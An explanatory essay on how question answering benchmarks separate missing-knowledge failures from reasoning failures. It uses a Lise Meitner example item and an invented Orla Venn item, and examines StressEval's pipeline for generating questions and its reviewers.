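# Knowledge-stress and reasoning-stress in question answering benchmarks, and how to check that a question depends on a missing fact

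## Where the answer to a test question can come from

A question answering benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to test a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, trained on very large amounts of text). Benchmark scores are the usual evidence for claims that a model knows a subject or reasons well about it. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks a fact that the question needs, or because it has all the facts and combines them badly. In *StressEval*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) call these failures knowledge-stress and reasoning-stress, and they generate questions meant to cause one or the other. A question can expose a missing fact only if the model cannot reach the answer without that fact. This is hard to check because a model can reach a right answer in several ways, and the answer looks the same whichever way it took.

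### Items, sources and solvers

Each item in a benchmark has up to three parts: the question, a source that the model receives with it, and the gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark marks as correct. The source can be a text, a table or a knowledge graph (a network of facts, each linking two things by a relation such as "director of"). The solver is the model or person that attempts the item.

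In *OneEval*, a benchmark of 4,019 such items, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the task as A = f(Q, S), where the model f computes the answer A from the question Q and the source S. They expect A to follow from Q and S. *StressEval* uses the same three parts but allows the source to be incomplete. This is realistic because many deployed systems search a collection of documents and give the model the results, and the search sometimes misses a page the model needs.

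In the formula, f also contains information. A trained model stores a great deal of information from its training text in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and what it can recall from there without being shown it is its parametric knowledge. To measure this knowledge, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used three existing sets of questions without their accompanying documents and trained Google's T5 models to answer from the question alone. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz-league questions, the smallest model they tried scored 29.1% and the largest 50.1%. Extra training on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 60.5%.

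The term "closed-book question answering" comes from exams that students must study for beforehand and take without books or notes. In a closed-book test, the solver has no source and cannot search. If the solver can look things up, the test is open-book. The easiest open-book version is reading comprehension, where the solver is given the passage that contains the answer.

Both kinds of test are still in wide use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short questions designed to measure only parametric knowledge. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests the same small models on the same questions, both closed-book and with a passage containing the answer. Every model did much better with the passage, but the relative improvement was smaller for bigger models, as one would expect if they already have more of the answers in memory.

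### Two example items

Two small items serve as examples from here on. They have the same form, but one is about a real person, the physicist Lise Meitner, and the other is entirely made up. Each has a withheld fact, a fact that the intended solution needs but the source leaves out.

| | Meitner item | Venn item |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lise Meitner is buried in the village of Bramley. | Orla Venn is buried in the village of Tarrick. |
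| Withheld fact | This Bramley is in Hampshire. | Tarrick is in Ashmere. |
| Question | In which county is Lise Meitner buried? | In which county is Orla Venn buried? |
| Gold answer | Hampshire | Ashmere |

The intended solution has two steps, from the person to the village and from the village to the county. The source covers only the first step. The name Bramley does not identify the county either, because England has other Bramleys in Surrey, Derbyshire and Yorkshire.

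### Reading, remembering and guessing

Most test writers expect the answer to come from reading the source and drawing an inference. On both items as they stand, a reader can infer the location only as far as the village. If the writer puts the withheld fact back into the source, the reader can infer that Venn is in Ashmere, because Venn is in Tarrick and Tarrick is in Ashmere.

Current models do this well when the chain is short. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) wrote a chain of real facts into each prompt under invented names, mixed in sixteen decoy chains, and asked for the end of the chain. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large open models, got every two-fact question right. At six facts, Kimi got 29% right and the other two did no better than chance. So a solver can fail even when the prompt contains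 every fact it needs, though this would be surprising with just two facts and names as plain as Tarrick and Ashmere.

Parametric knowledge can't help with the Venn item, because no training text mentions Orla Venn. It can help with the Meitner item in two ways. A model might read "Bramley" in the source and recall that the Bramley with Meitner's grave is the one in Hampshire. Or it might recall directly that Meitner is buried in Hampshire, in which case it would give the same answer if the source were blank. Direct recall is quite likely for a model trained on encyclopedias, because articles about the Hampshire village mention her grave, so the two names appear together.

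This direct link from the start of a chain to its end is a known problem in research on multi-step questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The solver is supposed to work out that the year was 1984, but "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together so often that a model can produce the right country without working out the year. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. They kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which they used as a substitute for training data they could not see. Yang and colleagues were worried about crediting models with reasoning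 they had not done. The problem with the Meitner item is different, because the solver never needed the fact that the writer withheld.

Memory can also give a solver the wrong answer. Meitner died in Cambridge, and a model that only vaguely remembers her last years might well answer "Cambridgeshire", whatever the source says about Bramley.

A model that can recall each fact separately may still fail to combine them. Detkov and colleagues also asked their two-fact questions without supplying the facts in the prompt, after checking that the model could answer each step on its own. The three models that had answered every question correctly when given the facts now got between 37% and 64% right. A model may thus correctly answer that Meitner is buried in Bramley and that this Bramley is in Hampshire, but give the wrong answer when asked which county she is buried in. These results are again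 with written reasoning switched off, and models that work through a question step by step are much better at combining facts they can recall.

A solver can also guess. One that knows nothing about Meitner can still tell from the wording that the answer is a county, and from the name Bramley that it is probably English. That leaves a few dozen candidates, so a blind guess will usually miss. Guessing is much more likely to succeed when the question is multiple choice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. It scored 39% on the older MMLU, which has four options, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

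If the options for the Meitner item were Hampshire, Bavaria, Vermont and Ontario, "Bramley" alone would be enough to identify the answer. The Venn item could be worse, because if Ashmere were listed with Kent, Surrey and Norfolk, it would be the only county that does not exist, which is a strong hint in an item about invented people.

Guessing of this kind can involve knowledge and reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) also hid the questions and showed models only the options. GPT-5 still got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, three other high-scoring models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that made no sense, or tried to infer the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct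 an ARC question, its reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. Students with partial knowledge do much the same in exams. Guessing is therefore hard to separate from knowing, and a benchmark writer who finds that solvers can do without the question still has to find out how they did it.

The line between knowing and reasoning is not sharp either. Most tasks need some of each, so *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places them on a continuum. Benchmark labels can mislead. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point to an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The question is in a logic section, but someone who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not deduce it from the question. They argue that final answers are a poor guide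 to how a model reached them, and that evaluators should also look at the intermediate steps.

Their point holds for the Meitner item, where "Hampshire" might come from the source and memory together, from memory alone, or from a lucky guess. The Venn item is much easier to interpret. A solver that answers "Ashmere" without the withheld fact has either guessed or found a hint that the writer left by accident.

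### Why the cause of a failure matters

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. If a model answers "Surrey" to the Meitner item, it may have learned only about the Bramley in Surrey, or the source may have included the sentence about Hampshire and the model failed to use it. The answer is the same in both cases, but the developer should respond differently.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing systems that search before they answer, treats missing evidence and faulty reasoning differently. If the search missed the relevant documents, the method rewrites the query and searches again. If the evidence was sufficient but the reasoning went wrong, it keeps the steps up to the mistake and redoes the rest using the documents already found. Searching again would do little for a model that already has the Hampshire sentence, and more careful reasoning can't supply a county that is neither in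 the source nor in memory.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall directly, and finds that letting models think before answering recovers 40–65% of the second kind. The usual remedy for a missing fact is better retrieval or more training data, but if a model has already stored the missing fact about Bramley, training it on another article about Bramley may be the wrong remedy.

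In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), models did substantially better when they were given exactly the concepts a problem required than when they had to find them in documents. Even with all the concepts supplied, they made mistakes, often because they lost track of what depended on what. Some errors therefore came from failing to find information and others from failing to use it correctly, and a single accuracy figure would not show how many there were of each.

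How much a single figure can hide is plain from the benchmark suite that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, set up at Google. It scores models separately on closed-book questions, on long answers that must stick to a supplied document, on questions with web search and on questions about images, and then averages the four. In the results of December 2025, OpenAI's o3 averaged 52.0 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 51.3, and the two were within two points of each other on search and on images. On closed-book questions, however, o3 scored 57.1 and Claude 30.6. With a supplied document it was the other way round, 36.2 against 62.1. Anyone who saw only the averages would take these for two very similar models. (Sticking to a document is closer to careful reading than to multi-step inference, so the comparison is not quite one of knowledge against reasoning.)

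Search agents, which are models that browse the web to answer hard questions, can also answer some benchmark questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how several of them did on the benchmark BrowseComp without any tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points when it could search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points. MiniMax's total is therefore slightly higher on a benchmark meant to test searching, at 73.0% against 69.8%, although DeepSeek gained far more from search. On new questions about obscure events of the previous 90 days, every model tested scored below 2% without tools.

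Mixed causes do further harm when researchers generate new questions from old failures, as Chen and colleagues do in *StressEval*. They call the problem "root-cause entanglement". Unless researchers first separate missing facts from bad reasoning, a new item can mix the two, and may then be mislabeled, trivial or impossible to answer. This could happen to the Meitner item even with a careful writer. One model might pass because it can recall the county, while another can recall where this Bramley is but fails to combine the two facts, and the benchmark would count both results as measurements of missing knowledge.

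## What knowledge-stress and reasoning-stress mean

Chen and colleagues sort a model's wrong answers into two groups. A failure is knowledge-stress if the correct answer requires information that is absent from the source and that the model cannot recover from its parametric memory. A failure is reasoning-stress if the source contains enough information to answer correctly, but the model still fails "due to misreading the evidence or flawed reasoning".

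A failure therefore counts as knowledge-stress only if it meets two conditions, one about the source and one about the model's memory. For reasoning-stress, the only condition on the available information is that the source contains enough to answer the question. The model's memory is irrelevant here, because the model doesn't need to remember facts that the source provides.

Misreading the source counts as reasoning-stress, although many people would call it careless reading. For example, the source might place Tarrick in Ashmere, but the solver copies a different county from the next line. Nwadike and colleagues use "reasoning" more narrowly and treat comprehension as something weaker that can also produce right answers.

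### A grid of failures

The two definitions depend on whether the source is sufficient and whether the model can recall the fact the question needs. The grid shows what a wrong answer counts as in each of the four resulting cases.

| | Model can recall the fact | Model cannot recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Source is sufficient** | Reasoning-stress | Reasoning-stress |
| **Source is not sufficient** | Neither | Knowledge-stress |

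The Venn item is always in the right-hand column because its village is invented. The source doesn't include Tarrick's county, so a wrong answer counts as knowledge-stress. If the writer adds "Tarrick is in Ashmere" to the source, a wrong answer counts as reasoning-stress instead.

The Meitner item as it stands is in the bottom row, but its column depends on the model. If a model never learned which county this Bramley is in, its wrong answer is knowledge-stress. Another model might answer "Surrey" even though it would correctly place the village in Hampshire if asked directly where the village is. This second failure isn't knowledge-stress, because the model can recall the fact, and it isn't reasoning-stress either, because the source is not sufficient.

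The two-fact tests by Detkov and colleagues showed that failures like this are common, and most people would call them bad reasoning. But Chen and colleagues divide all the failures they collect between their two groups, so each of these must go in one or the other. For knowledge graphs, they prompt an AI model to identify which of the needed facts are missing from the graph, without considering whether the solver could have recalled them. A failure of this kind would therefore probably be classified as knowledge-stress.

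The meaning of "recoverable" is also unclear. Thinking before answering helps models recall stored facts, so a model might fail to recall Bramley's county in a quick reply but succeed in a longer one. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write out its reasoning, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, so "not recoverable" in this test means that GPT-5.2 did not recover the fact under those settings.

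### From one model's failure to a label on the item

Both definitions classify a failure by a particular model, but benchmark designers label items before anyone knows which models will be tested on them.

The reasoning-stress label carries over to other models with little trouble, because whether a source is sufficient does not depend on which model reads it. Any model that gets such an item wrong has failed despite having the information it needed. The knowledge-stress label carries over less well because one of its conditions concerns a single model's memory. Chen and colleagues generated their new items from GPT-5.2's failures, then had reviewers check whether each knowledge-stress item requires a fact missing from the source. This check tests the condition about the source but not the one about memory.

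They then gave the items to ten models, including GPT-5.2 itself. These are the scores of five of them, in percent:

| Model | Text, knowledge-stress | Text, reasoning-stress | Graph, knowledge-stress | Graph, reasoning-stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 32.9 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 10.0 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 55.0 |
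| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.7 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 53.0 |

On the text knowledge-stress items, Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.3%, GPT-5.2 26.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2 15.6%. (The paper's running text gives Gemini 29.8%, which doesn't match its table.) If none of the models could recall the missing facts, these scores would be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. Gemini may have known the facts for the items it got right, or found a way around them. GPT-5.2 got more than a quarter of the items right even though its own failures were the starting point for them.

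The knowledge-stress ranking also changes a great deal between text and graphs. Qwen2.5-72B scored lowest of the ten models on the text items and highest on the graph items, while Doubao was second on text and last on graphs. This is probably because each model lacks different facts. Trouble with reading graphs does not explain the change, since the two models score almost the same on the graph items labeled reasoning-stress. Some of the difference may also come from how often each model guesses, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit.

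Labels of this kind also go out of date as new models learn more. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark of multi-step questions. Its designers meant the questions to be unanswerable without the accompanying text, but the newer Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% without any documents (on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words). A knowledge-stress label is therefore safest with a model and a date attached, as in "GPT-5.2 could not recall this fact in January 2026".

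### What counts as knowledge

No source contains everything a solver needs. Even when the source places Tarrick in Ashmere, the solver must know that someone buried in a village is also buried in the county around it. The writer could add that rule to the source, but the solver would still have to know how to apply a rule. Test writers have to take some knowledge for granted, and their choice affects whether a failure counts as knowledge-stress or reasoning-stress.

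For example, one arithmetic question in *StressEval* asks which plan is cheaper per month, using a table that mixes monthly and yearly billing. The solver must know that a year has twelve months and how to divide. Neither is in the table, but Chen and colleagues treat a failure to convert the prices as a broken reasoning step. They clearly assume that every solver knows this much, which is reasonable for any current model.

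Failures that come from not knowing a word's meaning are harder to classify. Suppose the source for the Venn item described Tarrick as "the county town of Ashmere", and a solver failed because it didn't know what "county town" meant. If the test writer counts ordinary English as background, the source was sufficient and the failure is reasoning-stress; otherwise it is knowledge-stress. Most writers would call this failure reasoning-stress, but they would probably call it knowledge-stress if a solver didn't know the term "appeal to ignorance", the answer to the earlier logic question.

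Gu and colleagues define factual knowledge as knowledge about particular named entities, such as the fact that Barack Obama was US president from 2009 to 2017. They call everything else "domain-general knowledge", which includes arithmetic, physical laws and the concept of an election or a university. They built two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names, so that only factual knowledge is useless in the second. A solver can still use the knowledge that hospitals have doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent, which Gu and colleagues count as part of the reasoning they want to preserve.

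This rule is easy to apply because software can detect names fairly well. It also gives sensible results for both example items. "Tarrick is in Ashmere" and "this Bramley is in Hampshire" are facts about named places, while the relation between villages and counties is general.

The rule works less well in subjects where most of the knowledge is not about named things. To answer one medical exam question, a solver must know which element causes "blind staggers" when it poisons livestock. Reasoning can't supply the answer, but the rule would count it as domain-general knowledge, along with arithmetic, because it involves no proper noun. Changing the names in a medical benchmark would not affect this sort of knowledge.

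Other researchers separate knowledge from reasoning by how specialized the knowledge is. *ARK* (2026), a benchmark for searching material that includes images, classifies questions that need only everyday common sense as reasoning questions. One example asks for the desk where the notebook is between the mug and the lamp and there are more red pens than blue ones. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, treats common sense as a low level of knowledge, on a scale of four: no prior knowledge, common sense, school-level knowledge and professional knowledge. A question about why steam cooks food would be general knowledge for Gu and colleagues and probably school-level knowledge in *KLEAR*. In *ARK*, its classification would depend on whether the labeler considered it everyday common sense.

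None of these lines is the correct one, but benchmark designers need to choose one and state it. Otherwise two people can agree about everything in a source and still disagree about whether it is sufficient.

### Derived facts and mixed items

A source can provide a fact without stating it directly, if the fact follows from other sentences. Suppose the source for the Venn item left out Tarrick's county but included that Tarrick is in the district of Lowmoor and that all of Lowmoor is in Ashmere. The definitions depend on the information a source provides, including what follows from it, so this source is sufficient and a wrong answer is reasoning-stress. A writer who labeled the item knowledge-stress because the sentence "Tarrick is in Ashmere" wasn't in the source would be mistaken.

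A model can also work out a missing fact from other facts it remembers. For example, it may not directly remember which county Bramley is in, but may remember that the village is in the borough of Basingstoke and Deane and that this borough is in Hampshire. Whether the county is "recoverable from memory" then depends on how well the model reasons about what it remembers, so weak reasoning can make a model appear to lack knowledge.

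The amount of reasoning a question needs depends on how the relevant knowledge is stored. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a school science question about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. A solver that finds the sentence "trees change solar energy into chemical energy" only has to match it to an answer option, but if the sentence is about plants instead, the solver must also know that trees are plants, which adds a step.

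Some items need both a missing fact and a long inference. For example, a source might list forty people and the villages where they are buried, and give the county of every village except Tarrick. The question is how many of the forty are buried in the same county as Orla Venn. The source is not sufficient and no model can have the fact stored from training, so a wrong answer meets both conditions for knowledge-stress. But if the writer supplied the fact, the same solver might still miscount. The knowledge-stress label would be correct by definition but misleading about what the solver needs in order to improve.

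*ARK* labels questions "Both" if the solver must recall specialist rules and then apply them. *StressEval* has no such label, although its knowledge-stress items are designed to combine a missing fact with a fact from the source. The lack of a label matters little if the remaining inference is short. If the inference is longer, a low score on these items could come from either missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

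### Sorting questions by what they seem to require

Most attempts to separate knowledge from reasoning start with the questions rather than with a model's failures. Researchers sort the questions, by hand or with a program, according to what a solver would seem to need.

Boratko and colleagues did this for ARC, a set of school science questions. They defined seven types of knowledge, such as definitions and basic facts, and nine types of reasoning, such as comparison and multi-step inference. Two types, "algebraic" and "physical model", are on both lists, and "algebraic" has the same example question on both, about the electrical resistance of an aircraft's navigation unit. Ten annotators labeled 192 questions, with at least three annotators per question, and they could give a question several labels in order of importance.

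The annotators agreed fairly well about knowledge but badly about reasoning. All the annotators of a question chose the same main knowledge label for 64 of the 192 questions, but the same main reasoning label for only 27. Boratko and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They give 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning. The second figure must be a mistake, since Fleiss' kappa cannot go below −0.5 with three or more annotators per question, but the counts also show less agreement about reasoning.

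Later work used two categories instead of the long lists, and a program instead of annotators. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to sort medical questions into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy ones. Across 11 benchmarks, it classified only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medical reasoning, got 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions right and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones.

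An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the classifier matched the existing labels on 81% of 100 test questions, split evenly between the two kinds. A medical expert who labeled the same questions matched the labels at about the same rate, 79%. On 100 questions from other benchmarks, the classifier agreed with an expert 85% of the time.

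These figures are good, but two things make them less impressive. A much simpler program that used only the number of words in each question reached 72% on the first test, because questions labeled reasoning-heavy tend to be long. Also, *MedXpertQA* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the training labels, reports that GPT-4o assigned them with the help of answers and explanations written by experts, though Thapa and colleagues describe them as expert annotations.

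The classifier's mistakes are consistent with the concern about length. It labeled one question as reasoning-heavy, apparently because the question describes a diabetic patient at length, with blood pressure and laboratory values. But the task is to choose a screening test for kidney disease, which the expert considered a matter of knowledge. The classifier also labeled a short question about a boy with bleeding joints and two affected uncles as knowledge, while the expert thought it required reasoning.

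The 32.8% figure also depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the collection. A third of the questions come from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and only 8.5% of those are reasoning-heavy. Without MedMCQA, the share would be about 45%.

The gap in scores has a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% on knowledge-heavy questions and 64.3% on reasoning-heavy ones, but much of this apparent weakness in reasoning seems to come from one benchmark, *MedXpertQA*. It is very hard for every model, and it supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Within *MedXpertQA*, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.5% on knowledge and 35.9% on reasoning, and within MedMCQA the two scores were practically the same. On four of the other benchmarks, it did better on the reasoning-heavy questions.

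A coarser approach is to give a whole benchmark a single label, as *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026) does for 24 benchmarks. The paper classes a benchmark as knowledge-centric if most of its items mainly require the solver to retrieve or verify facts, and as reasoning-centric if most require inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of changes. Eight benchmarks are labeled knowledge-centric and sixteen reasoning-centric. The labels are based on each benchmark's design, with no measure of agreement between labelers, and the paper describes several benchmarks as mixed.

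Some of these labels conflict with those from the medical classifier. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* puts PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions based on research abstracts, in the reasoning group, but Thapa and colleagues' classifier labeled 95.8% of it as knowledge-heavy. The labels probably differ because the task depends on whether the solver sees the abstract. A solver that has the abstract must work out what the results imply, while one that sees only the short question must already know what the study found. Both labels can therefore be right, the first for questions given with their abstracts and the second for questions given without them.

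The November study also looked for signs of the distinction inside models. The number of near-zero values in a model's early layers while it processed a question did not differ significantly between the two groups of benchmarks. But the researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before it answered, and these worked much better on two knowledge-centric benchmarks than on two reasoning-centric ones. Four benchmarks are a small sample, however, and the result may partly reflect how their wrong options were written.

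Researchers can rate each item on several scales instead of choosing between two labels. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) rates questions about dates and the order of events on 18 kinds of demand. Most of the items had low ratings for arithmetic and logic, even though questions about time sound as if they should test both, and the study concludes that these benchmarks mostly test knowledge. It also found that items with the same label could have quite different demands. Detailed ratings show these differences, but they describe the question and not what a particular solver knows.

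Kim and colleagues tested how well such labels predict the cause of a failure. They had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 multiple-choice questions from three Korean benchmarks for the knowledge they require and for how hard that knowledge is to apply. GPT-5.4 put 61.1% of the questions at the lowest level of application difficulty, where the recalled fact is itself the answer. Its application labels agreed with those of two human annotators slightly better than the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.60).

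Next they collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and had GPT-5.4 judge the cause of each error from the model's written reasoning. On recall questions, 69.8% of the errors were knowledge failures, but 21.1% were application failures, in which the model recalled the right knowledge but misused it. On application questions, at least 40% of the errors at every level were still knowledge failures. The labels therefore predict the usual cause of failure fairly well on recall questions, but they are a poor guide to why a model missed a particular application question. Since a model made these judgments too, the exact percentages deserve some caution.

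Questions that make knowledge harder to apply also tend to need more specialized knowledge. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues generated 287 questions, each needing the same knowledge as an existing question but making it harder to apply. Application failures rose from 37.3% to 76.9% of the three models' errors. To keep the knowledge fixed, they gave the generating model an explicit list of the facts and rules it could use. Without the list, 20.4% of the generated questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% with it.

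## How StressEval generates questions of each kind

Kim and colleagues make the knowledge in existing questions harder to apply. Chen and colleagues instead start from GPT-5.2's wrong answers. They have GPT-5.2 diagnose the failures and write new questions that should make models fail for the same reason. They call the resulting benchmark Dynamic-OneEval.

### From a wrong answer to a difficulty card

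The starting questions, or seeds, come from older benchmarks. The text seeds are from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The graph seeds are from ComplexWebQuestions, where the solver has to follow several relations in a knowledge graph, and the table seeds are from WikiTableQuestions.

When GPT-5.2 gets a seed wrong, it receives the question, the source, the gold answer and its own wrong answer. It then writes a short label for the cause and a "difficulty card" with two main entries. The bottleneck step is the step where the model went wrong, and the trigger is the feature of the input that set off the mistake. In the earlier question about which plan is cheaper per month, the bottleneck is converting the prices and the trigger is the mixed billing.

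Diagnosing a text reasoning failure involves some guesswork, because the analyzing model has to reconstruct a "plausible" chain of two to four steps that ends in the wrong answer, with a sentence from the source for each step. It must produce a chain even if nothing in the source supports that answer. The card therefore describes one way the model that failed could have reached its answer, which may differ from how it actually did.

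The analyzing model also can't attribute a failure to a wrong gold answer. For graph reasoning failures, Chen and colleagues instruct it to treat any difference from the gold answer as the answering model's error. This matters because the seed benchmarks contain many errors.

### The knowledge branch

If the diagnosis is a missing fact, StressEval leaves the source unchanged. Chen and colleagues reason that a model that failed because it lacked a fact will probably fail other questions that build on the same fact.

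GPT-5.2 first merges the failed question and its gold answer into one statement, K0. For example, a question about the maximum channel bandwidth of Wi-Fi 7, with the answer 320 MHz, becomes the statement that Wi-Fi 7 supports channels of up to 320 MHz. GPT-5.2 then picks a second fact, ΔK, that the source does state, and generates a question that should need both facts.

Suppose that GPT-5.2 had failed the Meitner item, and that the source also mentioned the county town of Hampshire. The pipeline could then produce this:

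| | |
|---|---|
| K0 | Lise Meitner is buried in Hampshire. |
| Added fact, from the source | Winchester is the county town of Hampshire. |
| New question | What is the county town of the county where Lise Meitner is buried? |
| Gold answer | Winchester |

K0 is not quite the same as the withheld fact. The withheld fact was that this Bramley is in Hampshire, while K0 is the conclusion that a solver should have reached with its help. Chen and colleagues prefer the conclusion because it is often unclear how to break a failure into steps when a crucial fact is missing. They treat K0 as a sealed unit, a "black box". (Later in the paper, ΔK sometimes stands for the missing fact, but the context shows that they mean K0.)

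This is convenient, but it means any failed question can yield a K0, even one that GPT-5.2 failed through careless reading. K0 would then follow from the source, and the new item would be a reasoning-stress question mislabeled as knowledge-stress.

For text, the model follows one of two recipes, HOP or SAME. A HOP question, such as the Winchester one, moves one step on from the original answer to a new one. To make sure the new answer is correct, the model must copy a short passage from the source that contains it. A SAME question keeps the original answer but asks for it in a more roundabout way, such as "The village with Lise Meitner's grave belongs to which county?", and adds no fact from the source. If it is unclear whether a HOP question has a single, well-supported answer, the model must write a SAME question instead.

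The recipes differ in how easily a solver can answer without K0. A SAME item asks for K0 itself, so a solver that can't recall or infer K0 can only guess. The answer to a HOP item, however, is always in the source. If Winchester is the only county town the source mentions, a solver can give the right answer without knowing where Meitner is buried. Chen and colleagues tell the model that the new question must depend on the original answer and must not include it, but they don't tell the model to check whether the question can be answered in this way.

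It is also unclear how the text sources come to lack a fact. The generating model receives passages with the ones that support the original answer marked, so at least some of the supporting text seems to be present.

The instructions for graphs are stricter. The generating model receives the graph and a list of missing facts instead of a single statement. Every question must use at least one missing fact and be impossible to answer from the graph alone. The graph must not contain any "direct, indirect, or shortcut" path to the answer. Chen and colleagues describe no program that searches the graph for such paths, so the rule depends on how well GPT-5.2 follows it.

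### The reasoning branch

If the source was sufficient and GPT-5.2 still failed, the pipeline replaces the source. GPT-5.2 invents a small fictional world with its own names, relations and values, and describes it in passages, a table or a list of graph facts. As in the Venn item, the solver can't answer from memory. A text source has six to nine short passages, and the solver needs at least two of them. A graph source has 30 to 40 facts about placeholders such as "Country_A", although it can keep some ordinary values, such as the name of a real language.

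GPT-5.2 plans the inference before it writes the question. The plan includes the evidence the solver will need, the bottleneck step from the card, a short worked solution and a trap, which is a detail that leads anyone who skips the bottleneck step to a believable wrong answer.

In one table item, for example, the seed pairs a table of a football club's results against its opponents with the question of how many opponents have the same number of draws as KS Flamurtari. The mistake described on the card is counting the named team along with the others. GPT-5.2 then generated a fictional table of ten clubs and a new question, how many other opponents have the same number of draws as Thorncoil Athletic. The answer is three, and a solver that includes Thorncoil gets four. The new question includes the word "other", which the seed lacked, so the seed's wording may have caused some of the original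 trouble.

### The two reviewers

Two language models then review each new item. For a reasoning-stress item, the answerability reviewer checks that specific parts of the source support the gold answer. For a knowledge-stress item, it checks that the question requires a fact missing from the source, which is the pipeline's test for dependence on K0. The consistency reviewer tries to solve the item, looks for contradictions between the source, the question and the answer, and checks that the bottleneck and trigger on the card occur. An item stays in the benchmark only if both reviewers approve it.

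The answerability reviewer can show that a source supports an answer by finding the right sentence, but its second task, showing that a question requires K0, is much harder because it has to rule out every other way of reaching the answer. Chen and colleagues print long prompts for the other stages but none for the reviewers, so it isn't clear how a reviewer should do this. They list the source, the question, the gold answer and the card as a reviewer's inputs, but not K0, although the error reports for graph items do include the missing facts.

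Neither reviewer checks that GPT-5.2 fails the new item. The pipeline diagram describes the surviving items as unsolved, but GPT-5.2 later answered a good number of them correctly.

The group's earlier benchmark, *OneEval*, relied more on people. For its hard subset, Chen and colleagues picked items that a large share of models failed, and human experts then screened them over several rounds. In *StressEval*, people reviewed only a sample of the finished items.

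### Scale and human ratings

The pipeline produced 449 failures from 4,100 seeds and 1,929 new items from those failures. Tables have no knowledge-stress split. The last three columns give the human ratings as percentages.

| Split | Seeds | Failures | New items | Answerable | Unambiguous | Faithful to card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, knowledge-stress | 1,000 | 78 | 468 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
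| Text, reasoning-stress | 500 | 146 | 388 | 98 | 100 | 90 |
| Graph, knowledge-stress | 400 | 114 | 432 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Graph, reasoning-stress | 1,200 | 64 | 347 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| Table, reasoning-stress | 1,000 | 47 | 294 | 100 | 98 | 96 |

Three annotators rated a random sample of 50 items (apparently 50 from each split, since all the percentages are even numbers). For knowledge-stress items, "answerable" meant that solving the question necessarily requires a fact missing from the source. Every sampled item in both knowledge-stress splits met this criterion.

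A split can contain defective items even if a random sample of 50 has none. If 6% of the items in a split were defective, about one such sample in twenty would contain no defective items. The result is therefore compatible with a defect rate of up to about 6%, or about 28 of the 468 text items.

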